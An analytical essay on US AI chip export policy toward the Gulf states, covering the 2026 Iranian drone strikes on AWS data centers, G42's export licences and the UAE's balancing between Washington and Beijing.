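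A more immediate worry is that China could gain access to the chips. Someone could ship them on to China, or a Chinese customer could rent them over the internet, perhaps through a company registered elsewhere. Remote use is probably harder to police, because inspectors can count chips but need customer records to find out who is using them. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* treats both risks as important but argues that the deals could also tie the Gulf more closely to American technology and draw Gulf capital into American AI.

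Cohen's ten-year question leaves out what these governments might do with AI while remaining loyal. A Gulf state could side with the United States against China for decades and still use American chips to watch its critics. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy write that both the UAE and Saudi Arabia have a habit of spying on American citizens, and that large AI capacity could strengthen their surveillance and cyber operations. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that a country could divert chips meant for civilian use to military programmes.

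Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed that American companies build some data centers in the Gulf with local partners but keep their largest and most advanced operations out of the region. Emirati firms would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. In return, the Gulf states would stop investing in Chinese AI and chips, pass their own export control laws and let American inspectors see who was using the equipment. This proposal is close to Cohen's mix of hosts, but he leans towards the Gulf, while they are wary of it.

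### The strikes of March 2026

On the 2024 podcast, Cohen did not list physical attack among the Gulf's drawbacks. He mentioned war in the Middle East as an opening for a diplomatic deal in which Saudi Arabia might receive chips as part of normalizing relations with Israel. His client summary counted the undersea cables through the Red Sea and the Persian Gulf among the region's strengths.

On 1 March 2026, early in Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the UAE run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure, and that the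 Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, considered this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. A source told Reuters that the affected customers included banks and other financial firms, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*.

The damage exposed a weakness in how cloud companies plan for failure. AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers with separate power and networks, so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. This works for accidents, which rarely hit several zones at once, but an enemy can target all of them. The strikes knocked out two of the UAE's three zones together. The damage in Bahrain was worse than the first reports suggested. In September, AWS said it covered several zones and exceeded what its services could withstand,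 according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

Some of the loss is permanent. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that after six months AWS said it was "unable to restore access" to data held only in one of the UAE zones, and that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. Customers with copies elsewhere could carry on. AWS had urged customers in March to move critical work out of the region, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*.

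Rana Foroohar of the *Financial Times* concluded that American companies had made a strategic blunder and compared it to relying on Taiwan for chips. According to TBPN Digest's *Are Gulf data centers a geopolitical risk* (2026), she also argued that Gulf subsidies had made building there artificially cheap and let the United States avoid the harder work of upgrading its own grid. Few of those involved agreed. In June a speaker told a forum that major companies "aren't going to walk away", according to Combs (2026), *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*, in an Abu Dhabi newspaper. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, toured the UAE, Kuwait and Bahrain the same month, and Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* links the trip to American interest in the region's AI.

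The UAE took the danger seriously. Iran's military had publicly threatened Stargate UAE, and the revised plan for the campus calls for smaller sites hardened against attack, as Stan (2026) reported in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*.

### Cohen's answer

Cohen discussed the strikes at the Hudson Institute in April 2026, after a week in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE. He said the Iranians "understand perception versus reality". In his account, a cheap drone blows "a small hole" in a data center, the pictures spread through Telegram and then the mainstream press, and investors who had never thought about drones get scared. He compared this to emptying a building with a bomb threat. He also acknowledged that the region really had been unsafe for a time and that companies had to take new Iranian threats at their word, but he was still "very long-term bullish" on the Gulf.

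Cohen is right that a threat can do commercial harm without another drone attack. But "a small hole" understates what happened to AWS. He spoke five months before the company gave up on the lost data, but it had already said in March that it expected recovery "to be prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). More money is at risk at an AI site, where computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of the capital cost. At Stargate UAE's announced price, 200 MW would cost $6 billion, including nearly $5 billion of equipment that a few drones could reach.

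Perceived danger also raises costs, because insurers and lenders charge a site's owner more if they think it is at risk, whether or not they are right. Cohen's own account suggests they may be right. He expected the war to end in a "sloppy peace" that would leave Iran with one to two thousand ballistic missiles and the ability to close the Strait of Hormuz again. An investor who believed that forecast would have good reason to stay worried after a ceasefire.

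Another defence of building in the Gulf is that nowhere is completely safe. Natalie Balents points out that adversaries could also attack American sites, especially the dense cluster in Northern Virginia. That is a reason to spread data centers out, but the two places are not equally risky, because Iran can hit Abu Dhabi with cheap drones launched from its own territory and cannot reach Virginia that way.

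Cohen therefore answers only part of the objection. He explains why the strikes alarmed investors more than the number of damaged buildings would suggest, but he gives no reason to think the next site will be safe. Air defences and hardened buildings would make sites safer but more expensive. Dispersing the data centers would lose some of the scale and speed that made the Gulf attractive, and would make it harder to train large models, which works best with all the chips close together. Yasir Atalan, writing in Foreign Policy, expects future AI deals to come with American security guarantees. If so, the United States would be taking on a military commitment in order to avoid a fight over permits at home.

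The objection is much weaker for the regional services that Soliman describes. A company that answers queries from users in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia can keep copies of its models in several countries and redirect traffic if a Gulf site goes down. It would lose equipment and some speed, but the service would continue.

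## Whether a Gulf state can stay between the US and China in AI

The Institute's heads have become less confident since 2023 that a Gulf state can stay between the US and China in AI. In December of that year, Cohen and Lee wrote that the UAE was reportedly positioning itself as a complement and "in some ways a competitor" to both. Meanwhile, Washington and Beijing were each urging Emirati companies to cut ties with the other.

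By November 2024, Cohen thought the Gulf states had to choose between the United States and China in AI. He said on the Goldman Sachs podcast that AI requiring the most advanced chips was "a binary choice", because Washington decides who gets those chips. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE were all leaning towards the United States. In April 2026, at the Hudson Institute, he reported that Gulf governments call their relations with China transactional and those with the United States strategic, and see room for both, with technology as "the one exception".

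In 2024 Cohen limited his claim to the most advanced chips and to the short and medium term, but in 2026 he applied it to technology in general. The 2024 claim fits the evidence better, because the Gulf states still use a lot of Chinese technology.

### What each side can withhold

In AI, the Gulf states, the United States and China each depend on the others for something, but some cut-offs would hurt much sooner than others:

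| What | Who can withhold it | Who would suffer | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| New advanced chips | The US government | Gulf AI firms, and American companies building in the Gulf | At the next delivery |
| American models and cloud services | The US government or the companies | Gulf users | Within a day |
| Investment in American AI | Gulf governments | American AI developers and data center builders | At the next funding round |
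| Oil | Gulf governments | China, and the Gulf's own budgets | After roughly 110 days, Cohen's estimate of how long China's reserve purchases would last |
| Telecoms equipment and other trade | China | Gulf networks and consumers | Over months or years |

Washington can block the advanced chips the Gulf needs most by refusing an export licence. The Gulf's leverage over American companies is its money, which matters most when those companies are short of cash. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has reportedly sought $50 billion or more from Gulf funds since early 2026, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026). Oil gives the Gulf some leverage over China, but threatening to stop selling it would not get the Gulf advanced chips, because China has none to spare.

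### What the chips cost, 2023 to 2026

Chinese companies had a head start in the Gulf. Calabrese's *AI and the U.S.-Gulf Tech Axis* describes how firms such as Huawei and Alibaba offered governments affordable packages of networks, cloud services and smart-city systems, delivered quickly and with few political conditions, while the United States mostly offered warnings.

In late 2023, Washington extended its chip licensing rules to keep chips from reaching China, and in effect barred Nvidia's best chips from Saudi Arabia and the UAE, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles, a Brussels policy website. The rules halted or delayed large Gulf projects, and Chinese companies then offered AI platforms with few or no restrictions on their use.

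G42, the UAE's main AI company, nevertheless chose the American side. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out purchases from Huawei, which had supplied servers and other data center equipment, as Fortune (2023) reported. Secret talks with the US Commerce Department had helped persuade the company. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to a $1.5 billion deal with G42.

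G42's break with China was only partial. Phenomenal World reports that G42's stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon. The UAE also kept working with China on 5G networks, drones and military technology.

In January 2025, in its last weeks, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of AI chips worldwide. It exempted a few close allies, none of them Gulf states. According to Lawfare, the UAE, like most countries, faced strict limits on the number of chips and conditions on their use. Cohen said in 2026 that Gulf governments found this "disheartening". In his metaphor, they had burned their bridge to China at Washington's request, only to be refused a visa on the American side. The complaint is partly fair, since G42 had given up its main Chinese supplier. But the UAE kept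 many of its ties to China, as the ByteDance stake was still in Abu Dhabi and military cooperation continued.

The Trump administration announced on 12 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply, as Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* recounts. The Gulf chip deals followed that week. The chips themselves took longer, and the licences came with conditions:

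- **October 2025:** the first licences under the deal with the UAE went only to American companies such as Oracle. G42 was still negotiating and stressed its safeguards against diversion to China, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*.
- **November 2025:** the approvals for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain depended on their meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", in the Commerce Department's words. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported the terms.
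- **February 2026:** G42 built monitoring to American specifications into its own data centers, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.
- **July 2026:** the Commerce Department let the UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies receive AI chips there without a licence.

The July rule made the UAE the first Arab country in A:5, a group of trusted export destinations, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). Membership would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, so the rule explicitly reimposes it on the UAE. Anyone not on the approved list, including state-owned companies, still needs a licence. The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and they must apply again if they have not become American companies by then, according to *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United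 Arab Emirates* (2026), in the Federal Register. G42's executives have since held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, The Next Web reports, citing Bloomberg.

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, say it is unclear what Washington got for easing export controls on the UAE. The Commerce Department's export control office, in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), cited Emirati support in the war with Iran, a commitment to prevent diversion, and a renewed promise to match Emirati data center spending with investment in American AI infrastructure. These are reasons for rewarding an ally, and none of them suggests that the UAE had threatened to turn to China.

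Qatar and the UAE have also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries. Phenomenal World describes its founding declaration as a pact to develop AI supply chains and the digital infrastructure AI needs. Joining signals which side a country is on, but it does not bring chips by itself. The July rule gave Qatar nothing, although Qatar had signed the same declaration as the UAE.

### The Chinese technology that remains

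Cohen expects the wealthy Gulf states to keep selling energy to China, their largest trading partner, and to try to take some of Iran's share of the Chinese market.

Gulf states also have some choice between American and Chinese technology within AI. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, runs models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in its data centers in Dammam. Alat, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, has a $2 billion joint venture with China's Lenovo to make servers. A government can also run Chinese models on American chips without buying Chinese hardware. Calabrese reports that Gulf officials say contracts and cybersecurity barriers keep their Chinese and American systems separate. Chinese-built 5G and cloud systems still worry Washington.

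Saudi Arabia has kept more of these ties to China than the UAE has. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* describes the UAE as going "all-in" on American chips, and the Saudis as relying heavily on American technology but staying warmer towards Chinese firms. Yet in November 2025 the US approved the same number of chips for Saudi Arabia's Humain as for the UAE's G42. The UAE's greater loyalty had not yet earned its own company more chips, and the country got better terms only after the war.

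Washington has also become less strict with China itself. Early in 2026 it began to judge applications to sell Nvidia's H200, an older chip than the GB300, to Chinese buyers case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. In November it approved sales of Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026). The Cairo Review's *Great Power Competition Makes Its Exit as Middle Eastern AI Ambitions Grow* argues that rivalry with China drives American policy less under Trump. But G42's deadline was still in force, so the UAE still had to limit its Chinese ties to get American chips, while Chinese companies could buy some directly.

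### Cohen's forecasts of November 2024

On the 2024 podcast, Cohen said he suspected the new administration would feel "a larger gravitational pull towards the Middle East". Six months later, the president visited the Gulf with chip deals. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University describes the change in US policy as a bet that selling American technology and competing with Chinese rivals would justify a greater risk of that technology reaching adversaries.

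Cohen's theory is not the only possible explanation for this. Four days before the inauguration, investors linked to the UAE and backed by its national security adviser paid half a billion dollars for almost half of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. A report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee counts at least ten later policy actions that benefited the UAE, including access to chips. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect a connection, but it does not show that the UAE got the chips because of the payment. The Biden administration had already begun to build closer ties with G42, and Saudi Arabia got the same approval in November 2025.

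Cohen also said that if Saudi Arabia normalized relations with Israel as part of a wider settlement, he would be "very surprised" if chips were not part of the bargain. Washington approved chips for Humain in November 2025 without normalization, so the forecast remained untested. The approval followed a defence agreement between Trump and the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, under which the kingdom would buy F-35 fighter jets and other American arms. Washington had therefore already granted some of what it might have offered in return for recognition of Israel, though it could still offer more chips or permanent access.

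Cohen's third prediction in the same interview was that each American administration would be tougher on China than the one before. He was wrong, at least for chips, because the H200 decision was more lenient.

### A year without licences

How much would the UAE lose if Washington suspended all AI chip exports to it for a year from January 2027, but let American companies keep providing cloud services and models there? The suspension would include chips that no longer need a licence.

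Under the 2025 draft deal, a year's imports would have filled about one gigawatt of new capacity, including 200 MW for G42. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because deliveries have been slower than planned in the draft.

Chips already installed would keep running, though broken ones would be hard to replace. The UAE would miss a year of growth, and its customers might sign contracts elsewhere.

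China could supply models immediately and network equipment and engineers within months, but chips would be much harder. Cohen and Lee wrote in 2023 that Huawei's chip subsidiary and its manufacturing partner could make hardware comparable to Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Huawei has improved since then, but Chinese companies would have little reason to buy Nvidia and AMD chips in late 2026 if domestic ones met their needs. Engineers would also have to adapt software written for Nvidia chips.

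Buying from Huawei would also break the UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China and probably end its chance of getting the American licences back. If the suspension lasted one year, the UAE would do better to wait. If it had no end date, the UAE would have less to lose by turning to China, and even inferior Chinese chips would start to look attractive. Threatening to cut off supply therefore gives Washington more influence than cutting it off permanently.

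Abu Dhabi could retaliate by holding back investment. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, or $140 billion a year. That is more than the seven main Gulf funds combined invested worldwide in 2025. Some of the money may therefore never arrive, which makes the threat to withhold it weaker than it looks. American companies that had lost access to their own Gulf sites would probably put more pressure on Washington than this threat would.

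Switching to another American supplier would not make a Gulf state less dependent on the US government. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes the region's plans as a huge bet on Nvidia, and G42 has looked at alternatives. AMD or Cerebras could protect G42 against trouble at Nvidia, but both also need US permission to export.

### Did the strategy work, or did it end?

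The swing-state strategy arguably worked. Letting Huawei in gave the UAE something to bargain with, since Washington would have had no reason to negotiate over Chinese equipment if the country had never bought any. Fear of losing ground to Beijing also helped to persuade the Trump administration to relax the chip export rules. In return for aligning with the US on AI, the UAE went from an effective ban on the best chips in 2023 to licence-free access for its government in 2026, and it kept its trade with China.

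The argument that the UAE can no longer stay between the US and China is that it has little left to offer. Removing Huawei's equipment was a concession it could make only once. Since then Washington has obtained monitoring inside G42's data centers and promises of investment, and has made American ownership the simplest way for G42 to keep its access. The Next Web observes that each concession has secured a permission "with an expiry date on it". On this view, the UAE could not refuse the next American demand and buy elsewhere.

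Each argument holds for a different period. Until about 2024, the UAE could use its Chinese ties to bargain for chips. It then traded away most of that leverage, and its later gains look more like rewards for an ally. Saudi Arabia has kept more of its Chinese ties, but it cannot get frontier chips in quantity from China either, so its freedom to work with both countries is mostly limited to models, servers and research. That could change if China starts exporting competitive chips, so Cohen was wise to limit his "binary choice" to the short and medium term.

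The 6 April 2027 deadline will show how much leverage the UAE has left. Abu Dhabi can still bargain if G42 keeps its chips under Emirati control. G42 was supposed to make the UAE's AI sovereign, but the UAE would lose control of the company if G42 had to sell a majority stake to Americans to secure the chips.
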